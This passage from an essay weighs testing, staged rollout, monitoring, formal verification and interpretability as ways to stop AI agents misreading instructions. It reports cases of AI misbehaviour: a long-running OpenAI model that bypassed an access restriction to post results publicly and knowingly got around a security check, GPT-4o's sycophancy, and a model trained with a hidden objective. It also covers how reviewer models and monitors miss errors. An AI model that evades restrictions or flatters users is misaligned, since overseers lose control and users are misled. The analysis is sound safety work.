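A pilot with a real robot had a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and 6 of 40 attempts at new ones. But the new instructions called for different combinations of picking and stacking, and Guo and colleagues did not match them with the old ones, so the new tasks may have been harder. The robot also tried each instruction five times, so the 80 attempts cover only 16 instructions and are not independent tests. The simulations are stronger evidence, but they too cover only models that the researchers had trained further on a limited set of layouts, and they don't show how a large language model would handle office files.

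Both studies systematically changed features that the original tests had held constant, and found failures that those tests had missed. Neither study tested literal misreading, since picking up the wrong block doesn't fit any reading of the robot's instruction.

### The feature nobody listed

Coverage is always measured against a list of features. Suppose the tester's ten features include folder names, formats and languages, but not which other programs use the drive, and her simulated drives have no other programs. Even if she ran all 9,765,625 combinations, she would not find out how the agent handles a drive with an indexing program that opens every folder each night.

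She would get little warning from her coverage figures. Suppose the missing feature also has five values, and all her tests use the same one. Her old list had 1,125 pairs of values, and she covered them all. The corrected list has 1,375, and her tests cover 1,175 of them, or 85 per cent, even though four of the new feature's five values have never appeared in a test.

Such a failure does not require a complicated combination of conditions. Kuhn and colleagues classify the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal velocity greater than that of Ariane 4. A test at such a velocity would have triggered it. Similarly, a test with one decoy file on one simulated drive would show whether the agent deletes decoys, but a tester would have to think of including the file.

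The best reply is that lists grow as engineers add the conditions behind each accident to the tests for the next product. Kuhn and colleagues recommend using the failure history of similar systems to set the number of conditions to combine. For combinations of a fixed size, the number of tests grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of features, so a tester can include many features that will probably turn out not to matter. She can also let details that are not on her list vary, for instance by building her tests on copies of real drives.

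A developer can also use past tasks to estimate how incomplete her list is. Suppose she studies 2,000 tasks that users gave to earlier agents and notes every feature that affected the right answer. If 12 of the features occurred in only one task each, then by the Good–Turing method, a standard statistical estimate, about 12 in 2,000 future tasks, or 0.6 per cent, will involve a feature she has not yet seen. An agent that handles a million tasks a day would meet about 6,000 such tasks daily. The estimate falls as the list grows and fewer features remain that she has seen only once.

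This reply offers much of the assurance needed, because a developer who has covered a long list built from many firms' experience has eliminated many more rival readings than one who ran the same number of random tests. But the Good–Turing estimate assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones, and it counts only features that the developer recognised. If she took the decoys for clutter, they are not among her 12. A growing list can also be misleading when developers train on it. Dong and colleagues trained a small model on further variants of the IFEval prompts, and its reliability on their benchmark steadily improved, while training on general instructions slightly reduced it. The model had improved on that kind of variation, but its score did not show how it would handle a kind that nobody had yet written down.

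Some features cannot be on any list before release because they don't exist yet. AI search tools that read contracts were once an example. Coverage makes novel situations rarer, but premise 2 still holds.

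## Staged deployment and monitoring

Both random and coverage-based testing aim to find misreadings before release. Advocates of staged deployment argue that a firm that buys the office agent can tolerate some misreadings after release, as long as each one is found early, while few drives are affected and somebody can still restore the files. Engineers who run large websites already work this way. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of advice for such engineers, starts from the premise that test environments never quite match real use, so some defects will reach users however good the tests are.

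### From copied drives to every customer

The developer of the office agent might release it in these steps:

1. An employee cleans up the real drive as usual while the agent cleans up a copy, and the developer compares the results.
2. One per cent of customers let the agent work on their real drives.
3. Ten per cent of customers get it, and then half.
4. Everyone gets it, and the developer keeps watching.

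A *gate* is a rule for deciding whether to go on from one step to the next. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, defines a gate with three outcomes. The developer deploys the agent if it passes its tests and the tests cover enough, and blocks it if it fails. If the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too low, the developer asks a person to decide.

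Google calls the part of a service that runs the new version the *canary* and the rest the *control*. If a new version fails on 20 per cent of its requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, it causes only 1 per cent of all requests to fail. This limits the harm to users but makes the failures easy to miss in the overall figures, so engineers compare the canary's error rate with the control's.

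The comparison is easy for a website, because a failed request produces an error code. But an agent that wrongly deletes the legal archive still reports that it has finished the job, so its developer has to rely on indirect signs, such as how often users complain or restore files from the recycle bin. Google also advises running a canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes. If an agent takes three weeks to clean up a drive, a two-day canary is too short.

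The developer also needs to be able to undo an upgrade. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes that upgrades to AI components stay provisional after activation, while monitoring leads to a decision to continue, restrict, escalate or roll back. A rollback immediately restores the previous version. A restriction is milder and confines the new version to lower-risk settings. For example, the office agent might keep working on marketing drafts but lose access to the records department. Long tasks complicate the switch between versions, because an update may arrive when an agent is halfway through one. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled this for its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one. Restoring the old agent doesn't restore files that the new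 one deleted, and recovering them requires a backup.

The security company CrowdStrike learned the value of staged deployment in July 2024, when an update to its software crashed customers' Windows computers. The update told the software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that all 12 of its "representative" automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so they never exposed the missing value. The first few updates of this type also had a wildcard there and caused no trouble on customers' computers. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value in that position, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

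CrowdStrike then introduced canary testing, staged releases to successive "rings" of customers, and a waiting period after each ring. Neither the tests nor earlier use in the field had revealed the fault, because neither had included the input that triggered it. Staged releases would still have limited the damage in July, because crashes are easy to notice.

### How many misreadings before a repair?

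Suppose customers use the office agent a million times a day and it misreads one instruction in a million, or about one a day on average. If they notice and report one misreading in five, the first report comes after about five days on average. The wait can be longer, since there is about a 5 per cent chance (0.8¹³) that the first 13 misreadings all go unreported.

The developer then needs time to respond. Let *N* be the number of uses a day, *p* the misreading rate, *q* the share of misreadings that users report, and *d* the number of days from the first report to the repair. The expected number of misreadings before the repair is

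1 ÷ *q* + *Npd*.

The number of customers doesn't affect the first term. When *q* is one fifth, an average of five misreadings happen before the developer learns of the problem, whether the agent has a thousand users or a billion. A smaller stage reduces only the second term, the misreadings that happen while she works on the repair. The table assumes the repair takes one day.

| Misreading rate | Share of traffic | Misreadings a day | Average wait for first report | Misreadings before repair |
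|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 1,005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 12 hours | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1 | 5 days | 6 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01 | 500 days | 5 |

Staged deployment is therefore most useful against common misreadings, where it reduces 1,005 incidents to 15. Against a one-in-a-million misreading, it prevents one incident and delays discovery by more than a year. No developer would limit a product to 1 per cent of its traffic for 500 days, so such misreadings will usually appear after full release.

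Six misreadings may be acceptable. If the agent moves files to a recycle bin, and someone spends half an hour searching after each mistake, the six mistakes take up three hours of work. Before release, the developer would need 3 million clean tests just to limit the expected number of misreadings to one a day.

This calculation assumes that users notice misreadings straight away, which is doubtful for an archive that nobody opens. Staged deployment works only if people notice the damage before it becomes permanent. Suppose a firm discovers that a contract was deleted only when a client sues two years later. At one misreading a day, the system would have made about 730 more by then, and a recycle bin that keeps files for 90 days would have erased the contract.

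Some actions cannot be undone. The agent might email a client's confidential file to the opposing side in a lawsuit, and no later repair would make the recipient forget it. Waiting for a fifth occurrence makes no sense when the first is already a disaster. Google's arithmetic covers only the availability of a service, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. For irreversible actions, the developer needs good grounds before release to expect that the agent will never take one by mistake, and a clean test record can hardly provide them. Alternatively, she can stop the agent from taking such actions on its own.

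A stage without complaints also provides statistical evidence. If 1 per cent of customers use the agent 10,000 times a day in total for 30 days, they use it 300,000 times. If users reported every misreading, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the misreading rate. Because they report only one in five, the limit is five times higher, at 1 in 20,000. These tasks come from real customers, which removes some of the doubt about whether tests resemble use, although the first customers may differ from later ones.

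### Two cases at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

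The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. None of the checks OpenAI used to decide on release specifically measured sycophancy.

So OpenAI had run a small trial before full release, and the update had passed. The trial mainly measured what users approved of and how they used the model, and people often approve of flattery. A longer trial with the same measurements might well have given the same result. Full release revealed the problem within days, but it also exposed everyone who used the update.

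This failure was closer to exploiting a scoring rule than to misreading an instruction, since the training rewarded approval and the model learned to win it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Nothing in the account suggests that the model took anyone's words too literally, and OpenAI's model spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

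The other case concerns a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it, and then restored limited access.

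In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit theirs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and bypassed a restriction on outside access to do so.

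The literal and intended readings of "only to Slack" agree, so the model did not take its user too literally. It followed the wording of a different document, whose writers had no authority over where OpenAI's results should go. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, but does not attribute this incident to forgetting. In another incident, the model wrote in comments to its user that it was deliberately getting around a security check, so this was not a misreading.

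OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. OpenAI made both judgements itself, and several weeks of limited use is a short record.

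Both cases support the general claim that early use reveals failures that tests missed, but neither shows staged deployment catching a literal misreading. A literal misreading may be harder to spot than the failures in these cases, because an agent that deletes every unopened file appears to be doing what its user asked.

The contest incident also shows that a rollback can't undo an action's influence on those who have already seen it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

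### What a monitor can recognise

A developer can check an agent's work as it happens instead of waiting for complaints. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend recording the agent's *trajectory*, the full sequence of its reasoning, its actions and their results. An agent may misunderstand an instruction at its first step without anyone noticing until much later, and often developers can find where it went wrong only by reading the trajectory.

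The simplest monitor compares each action with written rules, like the small program that blocks deletions of files on the retention list. Such rules are fast and predictable, but one that lists what to protect covers only what its author thought of. It also can't catch a misreading when the right reading is in doubt, because its author had to decide on a reading to write it. A rule about consequences, such as "Move files to a holding area for 90 days instead of deleting them", protects the acquired competitor's customer files even though nobody has decided what should happen to them.

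Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing agents only for the range of conditions in which developers have validated them. A detector could compare each new drive with those in the tests and pause the agent if the difference is too great. It would only have to establish that the tests provide little evidence about this drive, not which reading of the instruction is right. But a drive can look unusual without raising any question about the instruction, or raise one while looking ordinary. The detector might pause the agent over a drive full of Greek file names although the manager's wishes are obvious, and miss the competitor's customer files because they look just like the firm's own.

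A second model can review the meaning of the agent's work, which neither of these monitors can do. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such a reviewer for coding agents at Meta. It reads the trajectory at regular intervals, looks for known kinds of misbehaviour and sends the agent a correction if it finds any. In almost 43,000 sessions before they introduced it, their classifiers flagged 16 per cent for not following instructions and 6.6 per cent for unrequested changes. They had required at least 80 per cent of the classifiers' flags to be correct.

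Another language model judged that the agent recovered in 87.8 per cent of cases where it had strayed from its task and received a single correction. That figure has no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues note that agents sometimes recovered before a delayed correction arrived. In a separate experiment, the reviewer found misbehaviour in 15.1 per cent of its checks in sessions with corrections and 18.6 per cent in sessions without them, so corrections did help, but much less than the first figure suggests.

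Nanda and colleagues' main example is an agent that was told to use a particular review tool but read the code by hand. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the agent's actions with the user's words, but a literal misreading is harder to detect that way because the actions match the words. Their definition of the category also mentions the user's intent, so the reviewer might catch some literal misreadings, but they don't report these separately. They also don't know how the system affects kinds of misbehaviour they didn't list.

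### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

A reviewer helps most when it is right where the agent is wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

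*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. For ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, *ρ* was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. With an error rate of about 8 per cent, when one of them was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer whose errors overlapped this much with the agent's would catch about 40 per cent of the agent's mistakes, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

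Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small ones. Even so, a majority vote of six leading judges and five small ones was not reliably more accurate than a majority vote of three leading models from different companies. The larger group scored lower on one set of questions (91.5 against 93.3 per cent) and higher on another (71.3 against 68.0 per cent).

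Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found an even stronger overlap among models that scored texts against written criteria. They took the most confident errors of Jev, a model that only chooses from fixed answers, and measured how often language models made them too. The language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 per cent for independent errors. On six of the seven sets of texts with graded scores, Jev and all the language models also gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters' unstated conventions could explain this.

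That explanation would be a problem for the office agent, because its reviewer has to supply the requirements the manager left unstated. If the retention policy is hard to find and both models overlook it, their agreement shows only how such models tend to read her sentence. But both studies gave the models the same question and the same material, whereas a reviewer can see what the agent did, search the policy folder, and answer a narrower question, such as whether any deleted file was a contract. It might also catch an agent that runs a check and ignores the result, as some did in the failures that Liu and colleagues audited. A developer would have to measure on her own agent how much this reduces the overlap.

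### Asking the manager first

If nobody has decided how an instruction should be read, only a person with the authority to do so can settle it. Huo and colleagues advise firms to specify which of an agent's decisions a person must review beforehand, which a person can review afterwards, and which the agent may make alone. For the office agent, a person should review permanent deletions, payments and messages to clients beforehand.

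With this approach, the agent only has to work out whether it could recover the competitor's files, which is easier than working out whether the manager would want them deleted. If asking takes a minute of the manager's time, worth £1, and losing the archive would cost £1 million, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in a million, which in practice means always.

But if the agent asks, "Delete 40,000 files?", the manager will probably agree, because she asked for a clean-up. She needs to see that 312 of the files are contracts, and an agent that understood why this mattered might not have misread her request. A standard summary could partly solve this by grouping the files by type and listing the largest folders and any files that a written policy mentions, whether or not the agent considers them important. It should also cover the whole task, because deleting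 any one file looks trivial.

Too many questions can also make the answers worthless. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation in 1% of uses, which comes to 10,000 requests a day, and one of those requests conceals a misreading. Managers who approve every request without reading it are right 9,999 times out of 10,000, so they have little reason to read carefully. OpenAI deliberately made the first monitor for its long-running model cautious, and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Nanda and colleagues found that correcting an agent that had strayed from its task could make it stop and ask the user, a response they considered justified but not ideal. A developer can avoid many questions by making more actions reversible. If every deleted file stays in a holding area for 90 days, the agent needs to ask only before emptying that area.

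### Unusual customers, new software and new versions

Critics object that the first customers rarely resemble the rest. The firms that volunteer for a new agent may be young companies with tidy drives, while old law firms with scanned contracts wait until it has a good reputation. Its record at the first stage is poor evidence about how it will do at the law firms. The developer can instead choose the first customers at random. Suppose 50 of her 10,000 customers are old law firms. A random 1 per cent of customers would have a 61 per cent chance of including none of them (0.995¹⁰⁰), but a random 10 per cent would almost certainly include at least one. Unlike coverage-based testing, random selection works even if she has never thought of old law firms as a category. She still has to hear about the deleted contracts. If she already knows that law firms differ, she should give them their own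 stage.

Other situations arise only after everybody has the agent. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Monitoring can continue after release, and many changes spread slowly enough for a few early incidents to serve as a warning. For example, when firms adopt an AI search tool one at a time, problems at the first few can alert the agent's developer before the rest adopt it. But the developer can't stage other companies' releases. An operating system update that starts opening every file overnight for indexing could reach all the agent's customers on the same day, with no early incidents to serve as a warning.

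Updates to the agent itself are harder to handle. Ge and colleagues warn that changes to an agent's prompts, model or connections to other software can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. When Nanda and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.5 in their coding agent, failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7 to 13.2 per cent of sessions, but endless loops rose from 2.2 to 3.6 per cent. Even small changes can matter, and OpenAI concluded after its GPT-4o update that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

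Developers can repeat the stages for every update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends also replaying past incidents and known attacks each time. Replays catch old failures that return but protect less against new ones, particularly since agents given feedback often fix only the instance a user reported.

Frequent updates also limit what a clean record can show. Suppose an agent is used a million times a day and users report one misreading in five. If a version runs for 30 days without a reported misreading, the record supports an upper limit on the misreading rate of about 1 in 2 million. If the developer replaces the version after one day, that limit rises to about 1 in 67,000. The developer could combine the records of several versions, but only by assuming that no update made the agent worse at reading instructions, and an update may have done so.

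## Proof and inspection instead of testing

Testing and monitoring provide only behavioural evidence about an agent. According to Premise 4, developers know nothing else that could rule out a misreading. Chip designers and compiler writers have more than behavioural evidence about their products, because they can prove facts about a design without running it. Some AI researchers hope to do the same for agents, and others hope to learn how a model interprets instructions by examining its internal workings.

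### Five wrong cells out of 2,048

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a faster method of division. A year later Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that his Pentium got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that Intel's testers had already found the fault, which affected about one in 9 billion values, but the company thought it trivial. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

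Nobody could have tried every division. Even ignoring signs and exponents, there are 2¹⁰⁴ pairs of numbers in the common double-precision format, or about 2 × 10³¹, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 640 trillion years. Random tests could still have found this fault. A chip that performs a million divisions a second would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it within 27 billion divisions, which take under eight hours. If the fault were a million times rarer, the same chip would need more than 800 years for the same chance.

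The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, but in base 4. At each step it looks up the next digit (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table with 2,048 cells, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by four. The method works as long as the ratio of remainder to divisor stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If the ratio is 2.6, for example, the right digit is 2, which leaves 0.6, and multiplying by four gives 2.4, which is within the limits. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0 instead. With a 0, the chip subtracts nothing, so the ratio becomes 10.4, and no later digit can bring it back within the limits.

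This structure makes a proof possible. An engineer checks that the digit in each cell the chip can reach always brings the ratio back within the limits. She has to allow for a shortcut in the chip's adder, which sometimes makes the chip read the cell just below the right one. The ratio starts within the limits, so if every cell passes, each step keeps it there and the chip divides all 2 × 10³¹ pairs correctly. The proof takes about two thousand checks, while testing every pair would take 640 trillion years.

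*Formal verification* means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a design meets a written specification. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, researchers developed a verification technique suited to this kind of division in 1996, and Intel later used formal verification extensively. *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* reports that formal verification found several bugs in the Pentium 4 before release.

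### A compiler that refuses

The programming language Rust applies the same idea to memory. In older languages such as C, a program can give up a piece of memory and later use it by mistake, when it may hold something else. Testing reveals the mistake only if some test happens to trigger it. Rust's compiler, which translates the programmer's code into instructions for the processor, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the data it points to. This prevents such mistakes before the program runs, except in code that programmers mark "unsafe" or when the compiler itself has a bug. The compiler also rejects some code that would have worked, which programmers then have to rewrite.

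Intel's engineers and Rust's designers could state exactly what they wanted. A quotient times its divisor must equal the dividend, up to rounding, and a program must not use memory it has freed. They could also analyse the parts of their designs one at a time. The developer of the office agent has neither advantage. The manager's sentence doesn't state exactly what she wants, and no cell in the agent's network is labelled "archives". Writing the agent's software in Rust wouldn't help, because the agent could still delete the legal archive without a memory error.

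### Bugs in verified software

Even software with a proof can fail. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe spending three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They translated each program with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

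One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it mistranslate programs, including one that made a program treat −1 as larger than 1. All six were in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though another program caught the oversized values. They found no bugs in the part that rearranges code to make it faster, where all the other compilers had some. They also found no mistranslations by the newest version in about six years of processor time.

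Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One system, for example, relied on messages never getting lost or arriving twice, but sent them over a connection where both can happen. Three bugs were in the verification tools. One of these made the tools approve any program, even one containing a false assertion, whenever the underlying prover crashed.

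The other two bugs were in specifications. One system, IronFleet, carried out each request exactly once even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider carrying out each request only once to be part of correctness. The online shop that charged its customers twice had the same gap between stated and true requirements.

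Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in these systems' core protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result agrees with the CompCert result in that the proofs worked where they applied and the faults lay in what people had assumed or left out.

### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that proof could not prevent such errors. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model agrees with the world. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would probably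 have left it out of a specification too.

Smith gives the example of a program meant to split a number *C* into two factors. Its specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. She adds that neither factor may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications without doing what she wanted. Smith therefore proposes saying that such proofs show "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

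Other critics of verification made related points. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began a paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches the intuitive one. The blogger egdaylight connects Smith's essay with a later column by Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

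Smith's argument also applies to simulations, since they test a program only against a model. But it matters less when a specification has little to describe. Specifying division requires no facts about the sky or a firm's legal duties, so the Pentium's designers could do it almost completely. The right way to carry out an instruction to tidy a company's drive depends on what the company does, which laws apply to it and what its employees will need next year.

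### Proving that the archive will be deleted

Suppose the developer translates the manager's sentence into a logical specification that no file unopened for a year may remain when the agent has finished. She then proves that her agent meets this specification on every possible drive. Her proof guarantees that the agent will always delete the archive, and an agent that spared the archive would fail verification.

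In the notation used earlier, let *F*(*s*) be the set of actions that the formal specification allows in situation *s*. The proof establishes that *f*(*s*) is in *F*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*. To exclude misreading, the developer also needs

*F*(*s*) ⊆ *A*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*,

where *A*(*s*) contains the actions that the intended reading allows. She can't derive this from any fact about the agent, because *A*(*s*) depends on what the manager meant. If she simply formalises the literal reading, the condition fails in exactly those situations where a literal misinterpretation is possible.

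She can add exceptions for the archive and the backups, as Smith's programmer ruled out the factor 1, but she will only add the ones she thinks of. Having a language model write the specification doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying, verifying and controlling what agents do. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the original. A well-formed translation can still change the meaning, and a proof based on it then gives false assurance.

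However, the specification only has to stay inside *A*(*s*), as Rust's rules stay inside the set of memory-safe programs. It doesn't have to capture everything the manager wants. "Never permanently delete a file" is a cautious rule of this kind, and a developer can prove that a small program controlling access to the drive enforces it. But the agent could still move the decoy files to a holding area, which would disable the alarm just as deleting them would.

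Cautious rules can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

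### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research programme that takes on the gap between specification and world directly. They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for the most safety-critical AI systems. Their alternative has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
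- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that it fails to do so with at most a stated probability.

The verifier can check a system's output even if nobody understands how the system produced it. For example, the office agent might propose a list of deletions, and the verifier would approve the list only if it could prove that none of the deletions would remove a document the firm needed. The proof would depend on a model of the firm that included its contracts, its legal duties and the purpose of its decoys.

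Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε at 0.1 per cent and a clean-up of 1,000 steps, the lower limit on that probability is only 37 per cent.

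They also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But an agent can delete a firm's archive without an accurate model of the firm, though their argument may hold for a system capable of seizing power. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Bernot gave much the same reason for writing down test hypotheses.

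The specification is the harder part for misread instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. A Level 7 specification would rule out misreading, but nobody can write one if people haven't settled what they want in some situations. At Level 2, the specification is in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it. The manager's sentence would be at this level, and the developer would have to check whether the interpreter misreads it. The small program that guards the drive is at Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties.

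Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and mention that the requirement that an AI always follow human instructions is hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once. For example, the office agent could delete only the files that should be deleted under every plausible reading of the manager's sentence. This would prevent wrongful deletions as long as the developer had listed the intended reading. She might not have listed it, which is the same weakness that coverage-based testing has.

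Work on such guarantees has continued, mostly as proposals and partial results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several lines of research, including one that turns what a network has learned into code that people can verify. It notes that a physicist can usually write down how to steer a rocket but not how she recognises her mother. Knowing what a manager would want kept seems similarly hard to write down. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that allow formal analysis, and refine them as they work. It cites early results, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure, but presents the full approach as a vision.

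*AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make formal verification much cheaper, and hopes to prove the security of much of the infrastructure that AI systems run on. It concedes that verification can't eliminate all risks. Cheaper proofs would help more with verifying programs that protect a drive than with verifying how an agent interprets a sentence, because labour was never the main obstacle to verifying interpretation.

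*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is more pessimistic. It draws on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and argues that limits on certifying an AI system's compliance with a policy are fundamental as well as practical. A designer can work within such limits by blocking any action that lacks a proof. This also blocks the acceptable actions that have no proof, much as Rust's compiler rejects some harmless programs. But Dantas and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that no existing system gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task.

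### What inspection would have to find

Inspection can reveal facts that no behavioural test could. Intel had explained the Pentium fault as a script error that left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* describes how someone reconstructed the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. In fact, 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake. The 11 entries Intel hadn't mentioned had no effect on any division, so no amount of testing the chip would have revealed that they were missing.

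A developer can inspect a language model's parameters, just as the transistors could be inspected under the microscope. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out how a model arrives at its answers from its parameters and internal activity. For the office agent, they would need to find whatever determines which files it deletes, and show that this depends on what the manager wants rather than on how she worded her request. They would also have to show that nothing else determines the deletions in unfamiliar situations. Finding an internal representation of the manager's wishes wouldn't be enough, since a model can recognise what a person wants without acting on it.

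Anthropic came closest to this kind of explanation for simple tasks. In March 2025 it traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account could not replace inspection. Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Interpreting the results for a few dozen words took a person several hours, and a drive with 400 files would take far longer.

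That month Anthropic also reported an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams also studied the model's behaviour and training data, so their success was not due to inspecting its internals alone, and they already knew there was something to find.

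Later in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A similar method might expose an agent that follows the intended reading of its instructions only when some cue marks a test, which is the case where behavioural testing is weakest. A researcher would find the agent's response to the cue and disable it.

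Marcus Arvan objects that such research also relies on a small sample of situations, and this is a good objection to much current work. Researchers often label a part of a network by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the label, like a test result, rests on a finite sample. A part that seems in every example to respond to documents the firm must keep might respond only to those in folders called "Legal".

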